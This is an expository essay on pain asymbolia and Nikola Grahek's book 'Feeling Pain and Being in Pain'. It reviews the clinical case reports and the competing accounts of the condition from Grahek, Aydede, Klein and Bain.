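# Nikola Grahek's "Feeling Pain and Being in Pain" and the debate over pain asymbolia

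## What pain asymbolia is and what the case reports record

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition, usually caused by brain damage in adulthood, in which a person reports pain but shows no normal aversion to it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) counts about thirty reported cases. Most philosophers who know of the condition know it through Nikola Grahek, who used these cases in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001; second edition 2007) to argue that ordinary pain has parts that can occur separately.

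The first patient on record was Anna H., a 73-year-old shop assistant in Vienna who had a stroke in August 1927. Paul Schilder, a professor at the university's psychiatric and neurological clinic, and his student Erwin Stengel described her in *Schmerzasymbolie* (1928). Griffith and Kind translate the most quoted scene in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (2023). When her palm was pricked, she laughed, jerked her hand lightly, said "oh hurts, that hurts", smiled, and stretched the hand further towards the examiner.

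Jahn and Steinberg (2020), in *Die Schmerzasymbolie*, retell the case from the original papers. The examiners pricked, struck and pinched the patient's limbs, belly, face and tongue. They also used cold water, held an open flame to a finger, blew a shrill whistle beside her ear and burned a strip of magnesium in front of her eyes. None of it seemed to distress her. She plainly noticed all of it, rubbed the places they had pricked, and twitched at the strongest stimuli, but she never pulled a limb away or tried to leave. She lifted her skirt to show them a spot on her thigh and told them they could try there. She thanked them for hurting her so much. She also injured herself with a needle and a pair of tweezers, looking curious about it.

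Pain researchers distinguish two components of pain. The sensory component gives a pain's location, intensity and quality, such as burning or stabbing. The affective component makes the pain unpleasant and moves the person to do something about it. On the face of it, Anna H. had the sensory component without the affective one. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin (2003), in *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, trace the distinction to Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey in 1968 and connect it with two routes through the brain. A lateral route runs through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the somatosensory cortex, which handles bodily sensation. A medial route runs through other parts of the thalamus to the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, a region folded beneath the surface at the side of the brain.

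### Why "asymbolia"

Schilder and Stengel, who did not have that vocabulary, borrowed theirs from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. As Klein and Duval (2023) recount in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, the German physician Carl Maria Finkelnburg observed in 1870 that some aphasic patients had trouble with signs of every kind, and he proposed "asymbolia" for a loss of the ability to understand or express concepts through signs. Four years later Carl Wernicke extended the term to failures to attach meaning to things seen or touched. Asymbolia for pain would then be another failure of this kind, in which the patient feels the sensation but does not recognize it for what it is.

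Schilder and Stengel came to this diagnosis by elimination. Loss of sensation from a stroke ought to affect one side of the body, and Anna H. was indifferent all over. She was not insensitive to pain either, since she said that things hurt and rubbed the spot. They ruled out inattention because her indifference remained after some initial difficulty in shifting her attention cleared up, and because she could hardly have been inattentive to a needle she was pushing into herself. They concluded that the higher stages of perception were impaired, not sensation itself. A neurologist today would call this an agnosia, a failure of recognition with the senses intact, and Jahn and Steinberg think that label still fits.

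By 1930 the two men had eleven cases, all adults. The causes included stroke, haemorrhage, tumour, head injury and syphilis of the brain. After surgeons removed a tumour from her left parietal lobe, one woman of 44 complained that a prick to the finger hurt, but smiled and offered her other fingers. Some of the eleven recovered. Most also had aphasia, which is a problem because the main evidence for their pain is what they said. A few patients in this literature denied feeling any pain. Schilder thought the condition was common, but hardly anyone has found it common since. Jahn and Steinberg leave open whether he overdiagnosed it or other doctors have missed cases.

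### The six patients of 1988

The most careful series, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), came sixty years after the first report and described six patients with damage to one hemisphere. The cause was blocked blood supply in five and a traumatic haematoma in one, and the lesion was on the left in four and on the right in two. To be included, patients had to be alert and cooperative, with no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history. They also had to have no deficit in pain perception but show absent or inadequate movements and emotions in response to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Because the series included only patients with intact pain perception, it cannot show that people with such lesions generally keep it.

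The examiners used noxious stimuli (ones that damage tissue or threaten to): heat, pinpricks, pinches, heavy pressure, overextension of the joints, and hard squeezes of the calf and Achilles tendon. They also pretended they were going to slap or punch the patients or bring a needle to their eyes. Bain (2014) summarizes the paper's results in *Pains that Don't Hurt*. All six patients showed a "total lack of withdrawal". None of them grimaced, called the stimuli unpleasant, or grew anxious or angry with the examiners, and some laughed. Yet their autonomic responses, the involuntary changes in heart rate and sweating that usually accompany pain, were normal.

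The case reports are less consistent about autonomic responses than summaries of them suggest. Anna H.'s examiners looked for changes in her pupils and heart rate and found none. Either the condition varies in this respect or the two groups of doctors were looking at different things. Normal autonomic responses would not settle what a patient feels, since a body can react to injury under general anaesthesia, but they do make it harder to suppose that the signal never got past the skin.

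Three of the six patients and five control subjects also received electric shocks of increasing strength. Each person said when the shocks became painful (the pain threshold) and when they became intolerable (the tolerance). Endurance is the difference between the two. Griffith and Kind report that the average threshold was 5.1 milliamperes for the patients and 3.9 for the controls, and that the patients' average endurance was more than 600 percent greater.

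The results support a difference in endurance much better than they support the rest of the usual reading, that the thresholds were about the same. The patients' threshold of 5.1 is some 31 percent above the controls' 3.9, and the lack of a statistically significant difference means little with so few people. Three patients and five controls can fall into only 56 rank orders, so a two-sided rank test reaches the 5 percent level only if every patient scores above every control. It could easily miss a real and fairly large rise in threshold. The gap in endurance is far too big to dismiss on these grounds, although one extreme patient could account for much of an average of three. The shock test does support the conclusion that these three people sorted shocks into painful and not painful at strengths not far from normal, and then tolerated far more current than the controls would. It could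 not measure how a shock felt to them once they had called it painful.

### Deficits where nothing hurts

Asymbolics (patients with the condition) have deficits beyond failing to mind pain, which the name does not cover. Bain therefore distinguishes two groups of deficits. The first group consists of the abnormal responses to pain described above. Patients do not withdraw, grimace, complain, or show anger or fear. The second group consists of deficits that appear when the patient is not in pain.

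Examiners threatened these patients with hammers and knives and got no reaction. A man described in R. E. Hemphill and Stengel's *A study on pure word-deafness* (1940) was almost run over by a lorry. He could no longer understand speech, but he could still hear, and he recognised the noise as the horn of a lorry coming towards him. He did nothing about it. A patient in the same report explained that a lifetime of manual labour had made him used to pain. Five of the six patients in the 1988 series ignored spoken threats. They also seemed unable to learn protective behaviour and unconcerned about lacking it, and some came to serious harm outside the laboratory. Anna H. was not the only patient who injured herself. The early reports include patients who put their fingers into flames and a woman who jammed objects into her eyelids.

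Schilder recognized that the patients' lack of reaction extended well beyond pain. He reasoned that danger is danger to the body, so the condition could equally be called an "asymbolia for danger". He kept the name pain asymbolia because the missing reaction to pain was still the patients' most striking feature.

Some patients did react to threats or pain. One of the 1988 patients reacted to visual threats, and one responded to spoken warnings. One of Stengel's patients grimaced, and Anna H.'s face changed much as a normal person's would. Some of Schilder and Stengel's patients pulled away, but slowly and not very far. The reports also contain signs that asymbolics could still feel other negative emotions. An explanation of the condition therefore has to account for weak or absent reactions to threats such as hammers and lorries, as well as to pain, without predicting a general loss of emotion.

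### The disconnection hypothesis

Most of the later literature starts from an anatomical explanation that the American neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed in *Disconnexion syndromes in animals and man* (1965). Berthier and colleagues adopted it for their six patients.

A pinprick excites nerve fibres in the skin. The signal travels up the spinal cord to the thalamus and then to the somatosensory cortex, including a secondary area in the parietal operculum, the flap of cortex over the insula. By this point the brain has registered the type of stimulus and its location. On Geschwind's account, the signal then passes from the secondary area through the posterior insula to the amygdala, part of the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion. Fear, distress and the urge to get away depend on this last part of the pathway. A lesion of the posterior insula cuts it, so the patient can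 still tell that a stimulus is painful but has no emotional response to it.

Brain scans of the six patients showed lesions that differed in extent but all included the insula. Bergeron and colleagues point to one patient whose damage was small and confined to the posterior insula and the parietal operculum. Anna H.'s autopsy showed a lesion centred on the left supramarginal gyrus, a part of the parietal lobe that Schilder took to be the crucial site. Klein and Duval observe that this area lies over the insula, so a lesion of that size may well have reached the insula or its connections.

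Recordings from monkeys suggested how the hypothesis might also explain why patients didn't react to threats with a hammer. In 1980 Charles Robinson and Harold Burton found neurons in the insula and a neighbouring area that responded strongly to noxious stimuli, and some of these also responded to things the animal saw. Damage there might therefore blunt the reaction to a raised fist as well as to a pinch. But the same study found very few neurons in the secondary somatosensory area that responded specifically to noxious stimuli, which is surprising if the intact sensation of pain arises there, as the hypothesis supposes.

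A severed connection also cannot fully explain the indifference, because the lesions were on one side of the brain and the indifference covered the whole body. The route through the undamaged hemisphere should still work. In recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, the response to a painful laser pulse begins in the amygdala at the same moment as in the insula. Bastuji and colleagues, whose work Bergeron and colleagues review, infer that the amygdala gets its signal by a separate path from the brainstem. If so, a lesion of the insula would not cut the amygdala off from pain signals, which would make the normal heart rates and sweating reported in 1988 less surprising. The lesion evidence has also weakened, since no later study had reproduced the 1988 finding when *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reviewed the literature.

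### Congenital insensitivity

Asymbolia is easy to confuse with congenital insensitivity, in which a person feels no pain from birth. In 1955 the magazine *Der Spiegel* presented as a case of asymbolia an eight-year-old boy who had shown his father a bleeding hand and asked whether it hurt. Jahn and Steinberg think the magazine was probably wrong. The boy had never felt pain, whereas Schilder's patients had all lost a normal response to it as adults.

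Most children with congenital insensitivity to pain have a hereditary disorder that destroys or disables the thin fibres that carry pain signals, so they lack both the sensory and the affective components of pain. They burn themselves without noticing, walk on broken bones, bite their tongues and fingers, and often die young. Asymbolics, by contrast, have working nerves and felt ordinary pain for decades before they became asymbolic. They therefore know what the word "pain" means, which Bain considers a reason to take them seriously when they use it.

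Nagasako and colleagues describe a third label, congenital indifference to pain, for people who from birth can identify a painful stimulus but do not mind it. This would be the inborn counterpart of asymbolia, but convincing cases are scarce. Many of the patients in older reports may have had nerve damage that the methods of the time could not detect. The best candidate, a five-year-old girl with normal nerves, grimaced and pulled away from a pinprick but was indifferent to having it repeated.

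Bain also reports, following the philosopher Colin Klein, that asymbolics seem even worse than people with congenital insensitivity to pain at learning which situations to avoid. Someone who has never felt pain can still learn that stoves are dangerous and keep away from them. However, the comparison rests on separate case reports, and no one appears to have tested the two groups side by side. Nagasako and colleagues also write that patients with inherited nerve disorders often do not try to stop a painful stimulus from recurring. If the difference is real, missing unpleasantness cannot explain it, because people with congenital insensitivity don't feel that unpleasantness either.

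## Grahek's argument that pain can lack painfulness

Nikola Grahek was a professor of philosophy at the University of Belgrade. According to the bookseller Schweitzer's biographical note, he worked as a research assistant to the philosopher Daniel Dennett at Tufts University from 1994 to 1995. In 1999 and 2000 he held fellowships at the Hanse-Wissenschaftskolleg, a German research institute, for a project on philosophy and pain research. Wikipedia's *Pain asymbolia* places the first edition of *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* in Oldenburg. MIT Press published the second edition in 2007, four years after Grahek's death. The institute's profile of him, *Prof. Dr. Nikola Grahek (verstorben)*, lists the book as a 2001 MIT Press publication, which seems to combine details of the two editions.

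Grahek distinguishes feeling pain from being in pain. To feel pain, in his usage, is to have a sensation with the distinctive quality of pain and to recognize it as pain. To be in pain is to suffer from it. Martinez (2023), in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, quotes Grahek as saying that the quality of the sensation is "quite irrelevant" to whether someone is in pain, which depends on "how one feels (affectively, not sensorially)". Healthy people almost always feel pain and are in pain at the same time. On Grahek's reading, people with pain asymbolia feel pain without being in pain, because their pain lacks painfulness, the felt badness that makes a pain hurt.

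### The cases Grahek rejects

Doctors had known for decades of people who said they had pain but did not mind it. Surgeons used to perform prefrontal lobotomies, which cut connections in the frontal lobes, as a last resort for cancer pain, phantom limb pain and other chronic pain. Some patients instead had a cingulotomy, which destroys part of the cingulate cortex. After either operation, many patients reported that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. People on morphine often said much the same.

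Dennett built an argument on such reports in "Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain" (1978). The philosopher Murat Aydede lays it out in his 2005 entry on pain for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People ordinarily believe that pain is essentially awful and that they can't be wrong about their own pains. But suppose an alert patient sincerely believes that she has a pain and that it isn't awful. If she can't be wrong, then some pain isn't awful, which contradicts the first belief. Dennett concluded that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent and that nothing fits it. Other philosophers replied that the common-sense view could be kept with a small change, such as reading "essentially awful" as "normally awful".

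Grahek disputes that lobotomy, cingulotomy and morphine patients have pain without painfulness. Aydede, in a review titled *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, explains that Grahek thinks these patients still hurt because they show the usual bodily signs of aversion and complain bitterly when someone draws their attention to their pain. They have stopped worrying about what the pain means or how long it will go on. A person can lose such feelings about the long-term implications of a pain and still have a pain that hurts. The neuroscientist Donald Price calls these feelings "secondary affect", and Bain (2014), in *Philosophy of Pain*, notes that Price thinks this is what lobotomy removes.

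The clearest difference between the two groups is their response to a pinprick. Lobotomy and morphine patients react much as anyone would, whereas the patients in the 1988 series did not. Dennett had treated the milder condition, found in the lobotomy and morphine patients, as if it were the stronger one. Klein and Duval also point out that the morphine cases are weaker evidence because it is hard to introspect accurately on a powerful opiate. The effects of cingulotomy are harder to distinguish from asymbolia, since Aydede's encyclopedia entry allows that the two are sometimes similar.

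Some other calm reactions to injury can be ruled out more simply as examples of pain that doesn't hurt, because the people apparently feel no pain at all. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* discusses soldiers who seem not to notice terrible wounds, and people bitten by sharks who report massive pressure but at first no pain. Grahek is left with asymbolia as the only clear case of pain that doesn't hurt.

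### The reverse case

Asymbolia alone would not show that pain has two components produced by partly separate processes. A single process might produce the whole of pain, with painfulness the first thing lost when that process is damaged. Mild damage would then cause asymbolia, and worse damage would abolish pain altogether. Neurologists rule out explanations of this kind by looking for a double dissociation, which requires a second patient with the opposite loss. Klein and Duval describe the double dissociation as a central claim of Grahek's book. Others had already proposed it, and Klein and Duval think his lasting contribution was his careful treatment of asymbolia.

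The second patient comes from Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999), *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion*. He was a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the primary and secondary somatosensory areas on the right side of the brain, which handle sensation from the left side of the body. The researchers stimulated the skin of his left hand with a laser, which normally causes intense heat pain at a precise spot. At higher intensities he spontaneously reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid, located "somewhere between fingertips and shoulder". He was cooperative and articulate but could not describe it further. He rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "touch", "burning", "pinprick-like" and "slight pain".

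Grahek takes this to be painfulness without pain. Aydede thinks it may be the only uncontroversial case of its kind. Bain is more guarded and writes only that Ploner claims to have found one.

One reason for caution is that the evidence comes from a single man. His experience also kept some sensory character, since he could place it in his arm and it varied with the strength of the laser. And because he rejected all the words for pain, it is hard to be sure that he felt the painfulness of pain rather than some other unpleasant feeling from the laser.

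The anatomy also makes it difficult to assign each component of pain to a separate place in the brain. Griffith and Kind report that all six patients from 1988 had lesions of the parietal operculum, which contains the secondary somatosensory area. The two halves of the pair therefore involve neighbouring and perhaps overlapping damage.

Grahek concludes from the two cases that both components are necessary for pain and that neither is sufficient. Aydede objects that Ploner's patient supports only part of this. The man had an unpleasant experience that he would not call pain, which shows that unpleasantness is not sufficient for pain, but not that it is necessary. If Grahek has read asymbolia correctly, it suggests that unpleasantness is not necessary, because asymbolics correctly identify as pain an experience with nothing unpleasant in it.

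Grahek might answer that he means the full state of being in pain. Unpleasantness is necessary for that state, but only because he defines it that way, and no patient could confirm or refute a definition. Griffith and Kind make a related objection, that Grahek is inconsistent.

The more modest conclusion, that ordinary pain is complex, doesn't depend on Ploner's patient. If asymbolics have pain that doesn't hurt, then ordinary pain contains something that theirs lacks. Aydede points out that many people had said pain was complex before Grahek, including psychologists who relied on trained introspection and had never heard of asymbolics.

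### Introspection and the quality of pain

Pain without painfulness sounds like a contradiction to most people, and for a long time it did to pain scientists too. In a note attached to its 1979 definition of pain, the International Association for the Study of Pain described pain as "always unpleasant" (quoted in Aydede 2023, *Is Pain Representational?*).

Grahek argues that introspection can't settle whether pain must be painful. As Griffith and Kind explain his reasoning, a person who examines her own experience can discover, at best, what all her own pains have had in common. It doesn't follow that every possible pain has that feature.

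This is a fair point, and it blocks the quick reply that asymbolics can't have pain because pain hurts by definition. But Grahek still relies on introspection, and his argument now depends more on the reports of people with brain damage, many of them aphasic. He is entitled to trust a report of one experience more than a generalization about all experiences, but he needs that report to be reliable.

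Grahek follows the philosopher Roger Trigg's *Pain and Emotion* (1970) in holding that a distinctive quality of the sensation, rather than painfulness, makes an experience a pain. This quality distinguishes a toothache from grief, which is also painful in a sense, and from other unpleasant sensations, such as nausea. Pains of different sorts all share it. Ploner's patient fits this account well because he had the unpleasantness without the quality and didn't recognize what he felt as pain.

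### An inert sensation

Grahek thinks the quality can do very little else by itself. He argues that asymbolia reveals "the pure juice or essence of pain experience", a "blunt, fleshless, inert sensation" that points to nothing beyond itself, leaves no trace in memory and cannot move the body or the mind.

Grahek follows pain scientists in giving pain two functions. It makes people move away from whatever is about to injure them, and once they are injured, it makes them guard the damaged part so that it can heal. The second function seems to depend partly on different nerve fibres from the first. Asymbolics have the sensation of pain but get neither benefit from it. Grahek infers that the sensation has no biological value without painfulness.

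The case reports support a weaker description of the sensation than "inert". Anna H. rubbed the places where the examiners had pricked her, so her sensation had some effect on what she did, though it clearly failed to protect her.

It also would not follow that the sensory component is useless in ordinary pain. Even if it cannot move someone to act on its own, it can help direct the action when the other components are present. Ploner's patient, who lacked the sensory component, wanted to avoid the stimulus but could not tell whether it was at his fingertips or his shoulder. With so little information, he would have had trouble knowing which part of his body to pull out of a fire.

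Grahek adopts the disconnection hypothesis to explain why the pain lacks painfulness. He gives special attention to area 7b, which is next to the insula and contains neurons that Robinson and Burton had found to respond to both sights and noxious stimuli. He compares asymbolia with a condition he calls "threat hypersymbolia", in which the link between sight and pain seems too strong. After damage to his right parietal cortex, one patient felt a burning pain in his left hand whenever he saw something approach it, and the hand jerked away involuntarily, although nothing had touched him.

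Aydede admires this part of the book but thinks it leaves the central fact unexplained. A patient who can't connect the sight of a needle with the feeling of a prick might well be careless around needles, but the prick should still hurt. Blind people can't make that connection either, and they don't tend to have asymbolia.

Aydede conjectures that the damaged region is instead the main gateway between the brain's analysis of a noxious stimulus and the areas that control movement. He also suggests that the unpleasantness of pain consists at least partly in getting ready to move. If both guesses are right, the results of the sensory analysis never reach the motor areas in asymbolics, so their pain doesn't hurt. This explanation has the advantage of addressing the feeling itself, but Aydede offers it as an intuition from reading the literature and had no direct test of it.

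Martinez has a different objection to Grahek's model, in which one part of the brain determines whether an event counts as pain, another determines whether it should feel bad, and a connection combines the results. He thinks this is too crude because both parts need much the same information. How hot the skin is and how close it is to burning, for example, matter both to whether there is a pain and to how bad it should feel. He proposes treating the two components as successive stages in a process that starts with information about the body and ends with a command to act. A lesion could still interrupt this process between the stages, so his proposal keeps Grahek's separation of sensation from painfulness. But it drops the idea that painfulness is a separate ingredient added to a finished sensation.

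### Against subjectivism and objectivism

Grahek also uses asymbolia against two philosophical theories of pain. One is subjectivism, which he defines as the view that the sensation, with its distinctive feel, is the essential and central component of pain. He replies that asymbolics have this sensation, but it plays none of pain's normal roles.

Aydede doubts that anyone holds subjectivism in this form. He understands it as the theory that pain is essentially subjective and exists from the point of view of the person who has it. Subjectivists don't have to make any claim about pain's effects. They can agree that the asymbolic's sensation has lost its usual effects and still call it a pain because of how it feels. Aydede thinks they would be wise to leave effects out of their theory altogether. Grahek can't easily object, because he also relies on pain's distinctive quality to distinguish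 pains from everything else.

The subjectivist has another reply. The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire, in *Relationship problems belie painful truth* (Times Higher Education, 2007), agrees that asymbolia refutes anyone who locates the essence of pain in its sensory component. But how a pain feels includes how nasty it feels, and asymbolics lack that part of the experience. Given Aydede's and Derbyshire's points, Grahek's argument works only against a philosopher who thinks both that the sensory quality is the whole essence of pain and that this quality is what makes pain useful.

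Grahek argues against objectivism, the view that to feel pain is to perceive or represent damage to the body. Asymbolics consistently smile or laugh while examiners hurt them, and he infers that their pain does not represent any damage "for them". He concludes that the sensation alone represents nothing, and that any information pain carries about damage must come from its "emotional-cognitive component".

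This is the book's weakest argument. Aydede imagines a driver in a desert who sees a road sign warning of falling rocks and laughs because that is what it warns of. What a signal represents doesn't always depend on how its receiver reacts to it. Likewise, a sensation that tissue damage regularly causes might represent damage even in someone who finds the sensation funny. An objectivist could also hold that the sensation represents damage in ordinary pain but not when it occurs alone.

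Grahek's words "for them" suggest that he was thinking of what the pain means to the patients, and perhaps it does mean nothing to them. But objectivists usually make a claim about the experience itself, and that claim can be true whatever the pain means to the patients. It is also unclear whether the patients failed to understand that they were being hurt. Derbyshire thinks they understood intellectually that the stimulus was damaging and a threat, but didn't feel it as a threat. Aydede complains that the doctors didn't record what the patients thought about this as carefully as a philosopher would want.

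In his 2023 paper, Aydede argues that pains do not represent bodily damage in the way that reductive versions of objectivism require. He reasons from how people use the concept of pain, since they will say that a toe hurts even when they know nothing is wrong with it. He does not defend a theory of his own here.

Derbyshire also rejects objectivism for a related reason. He cites a classic study of injured people arriving at a hospital casualty department, in which almost 40 percent reported no pain and another 40 percent reported more pain than their injuries would suggest. An objectivist can call these misperceptions, but then a sense whose function is to detect damage would misperceive it very often. Such evidence bears on objectivism more directly than the laughter of asymbolics does.

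Grahek proposes instead that the emotional component of pain carries the information about damage, and this also puzzles Aydede. He thinks that if either component seems to represent nothing, it is the unpleasantness. A burning sensation in the hand at least appears to be about the hand, but it is much less obvious what the unpleasantness of the burning could be about.

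## Klein and Bain on the loss of care for the body

Bain imagines two people, Norm and Abe, who each have a hand in scalding water. Norm is healthy, and Abe has had asymbolia since a recent stroke. Both say they feel pain. Norm pulls his hand out, grimaces and resents the people who put it there. Abe leaves his hand in the water, laughs and says he doesn't mind.

If Grahek is right, Abe's pain lacks painfulness, which would explain why he leaves his hand in the water. But it wouldn't explain why he also ignores someone coming at him with a hammer, or a warning that a needle is coming. Norm gets out of the way of such threats even though nothing hurts yet. Bain calls this the "scope challenge" and notes that Klein had made the same objection in other terms.

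Grahek could reply with his suggestion that the lesion may cut the brain's emotional system off from sight and hearing as well as touch, which would explain why a patient doesn't dodge a hammer. But someone who believes a spoken warning has a good reason to move even if the words stir no emotion in him. Grahek also suggests that a brain incapable of painful pain fails to associate the sight of a threat with pain or injury. Bain answers that even people with congenital insensitivity try to avoid injury, so fear of pain can't be the only reason to dodge a hammer. Abe also had decades of ordinary pain before his stroke from which to learn that hammers can hurt and injure him.

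The spoken warnings are the weakest part of this evidence, because many of the patients in the early reports had trouble with language. But even without the warnings, the patients' responses to the hammers and the lorry need explaining.

Bain also considers whether Abe is just tougher than Norm. He defines toughness as a high threshold for how unpleasant a pain must be before a person calls it intolerable, whereas the 1988 shock test measured tolerance of current. But tough people still wince at a sudden new pain and duck to avoid being hit.

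### Pain as a command

Klein bases his explanation of Abe on imperativism, a theory that asymbolia seems to refute. Imperativists hold that a pain is, or contains, a command from the body to protect a part of it. Most of them think the command accounts only for the unpleasantness of a pain, or that it comes with a report of what is happening in the body. In *Imperativism: The Big Picture* (2015), a blog post introducing his book *What the Body Commands*, Klein defends a "pure" version, on which a pain is only a command. As far as he knows, he is the only person who holds this view.

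He writes the content of every pain in one form:

*Keep B from E (with priority P)!*

B is a body part, E is a type of action, and P is a ranking that reflects the pain's intensity. The pain of a sprained ankle commands a person to keep the ankle from bearing weight. Norm's pain might command him, with very high priority, to keep the skin of his hand from touching the water.

Klein treats pain as a command to protect a part of the body. A person can obey or disobey a command, but the command can't be true or false. Klein uses this to explain pain in an amputated hand. The pain commands the person to protect a hand that isn't there, much as someone might say "close the door" in a room without a door. The command falsely presupposes that the hand exists, but it doesn't state that it does.

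In a review of *What the Body Commands*, Bain (2017) sets out Klein's main argument for the theory. Klein thinks that when people with congenital insensitivity die young, the main cause is an accumulation of small injuries rather than dramatic accidents, because these people never rest the damaged part. He concludes that pain's main function is to make people protect an injury while it heals. A command can do this, but Klein thinks information about the injury would not move anyone by itself. Bain doubts that this account fits every pain. A person who leaps out of a scalding shower seems to be defending himself against injury, and recuperation comes later.

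Abe's case threatens this theory because his pain doesn't motivate him to act. If a pain is only a command to act, it is hard to see how he could have the pain and feel no pressure to obey. A theory with a separate sensory component could say that Abe has kept that component and lost the rest. Klein's theory has no such component, so he can't give this answer. In *Imperativism: But what about…?* (2015), he ranks pains that don't motivate as the most serious objection he faces, ahead of headaches and phantom limbs.

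### Commands without authority

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein (2015) argues that Grahek mischaracterized the condition. On Klein's account, Abe's pain is intact, but he has lost the capacity to care about the integrity of his body. Klein and Duval quote the paper's description of how asymbolics regard cuts, burns and scrapes: they "can no longer conceive of why such events are bad".

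Klein uses an account of authority from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz to explain how indifference to the body could deprive a command of its force. Someone who accepts an authority takes its commands as reasons to act, without first asking whether each one is wise. Klein thinks people accept their bodies as authorities because they care about them. If someone stops caring about their body, it still issues commands, but they no longer take them as reasons to act. The same loss of care explains why Abe ignores the hammer.

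A reader of Klein's blog pointed out that soldiers can reason their way out of obeying an order, for example by working out that it is illegal, but a man running from a wolf on a bad ankle will limp even if he is certain that he ought to ignore the ankle. The reader concluded that pain looks more like a shove than an order. Klein replied that people never decided to accept the body's authority. Their acceptance rests on a kind of care that comes before reflection, and there are good biological reasons why they can't easily argue themselves out of it.

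From this theory, Klein predicts that pain will fail to motivate only where the body's authority has broken down more widely. He suggests that people experience this breakdown as a feeling of detachment, as in depersonalization. He had such an experience at 13, when doctors gave him morphine for a badly broken ankle. The pain was still there, but it no longer seemed to have much to do with him.

A patient who ignored his pains but reliably dodged hammers and heeded warnings would refute this prediction. Nobody has described a clear case, but not all of the 1988 patients ignored every threat, so the evidence fits Klein's account less closely than he needs. Carrothers (2023), in *Is Pain Necessarily Unpleasant*, argues from the patients' testimony that not all of them lacked care for their bodies. The deficits usually occur together, but this supports Klein less than it might seem to, since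 one lesion can damage two neighbouring systems with different functions.

Morphine is a problematic example for Klein. He reports that it made him indifferent to nearly everything, including his upcoming surgery, whereas asymbolics seem to keep other negative emotions. And if morphine made patients stop caring about their bodies, they should also be indifferent to a new pinprick, yet they still react to it. Klein could say that they lose only some of this care, but then he would need to explain why they still react to new pains.

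### Bain's reply

Bain accepts that Abe doesn't care about his body and that this explains Abe's response to the hammer. His 2014 paper attacks the other half of Klein's explanation, which Klein gave in an unpublished manuscript. Bain took Klein to be saying that Abe's pain is as unpleasant as Norm's but doesn't move him. Klein agreed in correspondence that his account did not explain the difference between the two men by how unpleasant their pain was.

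If Abe's pain is that unpleasant, it is puzzling that he doesn't wince or get angry with the people scalding him, and that he says it doesn't bother him. Klein might reply that Abe only means that the pain doesn't move him to do anything, which Bain finds implausible. The wording of the case reports fits Klein's reply a little better than Bain allows. Some patients said the stimuli didn't "bother" them or were "nothing", and neither phrase is quite a considered denial that the pain was unpleasant. Klein would have more difficulty explaining why the patients didn't grimace.

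Bain's main objection is that Klein hasn't shown why care for the body should matter to someone in unpleasant pain. People leave a room to escape a horrible noise without caring about the room, and usually without thinking about their ears. They want the noise to stop because it is horrible. Likewise, a man who didn't care about the state of his hand should still want to be rid of an agonizing feeling in it.

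In the version of imperativism that Klein had published by then, in 2007, a pain commands a person to stop what he is doing. It isn't obvious why such a command would fail to motivate someone who doesn't care about his body. Klein could add a warning to the command, so that it became "stop, or your hand will be damaged". People who don't care about their hands would naturally ignore the warning. But then information about damage would be what motivates people, and imperativists introduced commands because they thought information couldn't do that.

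### Evaluativism

Bain's alternative is evaluativism, which says that being in unpleasant pain has two parts:

1. The person has a bodily experience that represents a part of his own body as damaged or under threat of damage.
2. The same experience also represents that damage or threat as bad.

Norm's and Abe's experiences both meet the first clause, since both men feel that the water is damaging their hands, but only Norm's meets the second. Bain argues that damage to a body can strike someone as bad, in the relevant sense, only if he cares about that body. Abe doesn't care about his, so the damage doesn't strike him as bad and his pain isn't unpleasant. He therefore has no reason to wince or pull away. In his manuscript, Klein instead claims that a lack of care leaves the pain unpleasant but stops the unpleasantness from motivating the person.

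Bain compares this with fear. Two people see that a falling rock will break a vase, but only the one who cares about the vase is afraid for it. Unlike fear, recognizing damage doesn't require care, since someone can believe that a drought is harming an orchid without minding.

This is why Bain rejects other accounts of unpleasantness. The philosopher George Pitcher, for example, held that a pain is unpleasant because the person wants the experience to stop. That desire is about an experience, so Abe's lack of interest in his body gives no reason to expect it to disappear. According to evaluativism, the unpleasantness itself depends on an attitude to the body, so Bain can explain both the scalding water and the hammer by the same loss of care for the body.

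An obvious objection is that people can judge something to be bad without caring about it. A man might sincerely agree that a stranger's broken leg is a bad thing and feel nothing. Bain replies that he is describing an experience rather than a judgment. In unpleasant pain, the damage strikes a person as something to be avoided, and he thinks only someone who cares can have that experience. This is plausible, but Bain mostly supports it with analogies to fear and desire. He admits that he has no theory of how an experience comes to represent badness, and no proof that it requires care. His explanation of Abe depends on that requirement. Bain also makes his conclusions conditional on Abe being a typical case of a real condition.

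### What Klein's book changes

*What the Body Commands* appeared in 2015, after Bain's paper, and weakens several of its objections. Klein now holds that a pain is a command, issued by the body, to protect a part of the body, and he separates pain from suffering. He tentatively proposes that a pain is unpleasant when the person also commands himself not to have it. A pain without this second command would not be unpleasant, so Klein no longer has to say that Abe is in agony and fails to notice.

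Klein's appeal to authority also lets him give a reasonable explanation of why care matters. It is much easier to see why a command would lose its force when a person no longer recognizes the authority of whoever issued it than why indifference to the body would stop an unpleasant feeling from bothering them.

But the answer covers only the body's command. To explain why Abe doesn't wince, Klein also has to explain why Abe never commands himself to be rid of the pain. In his review, Bain suggests that Klein is tempted to say that people issue this second command because the persistent urge a pain gives them is irksome, and Abe's pain gives him no such urge. Yet Klein also traces the second command to natural selection and to the association of pain with negative emotions, and it isn't clear why these wouldn't lead Abe to issue it too. Bain also points out that an urge needn't be irksome,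 giving the example of the urge to stop running at the edge of a cliff.

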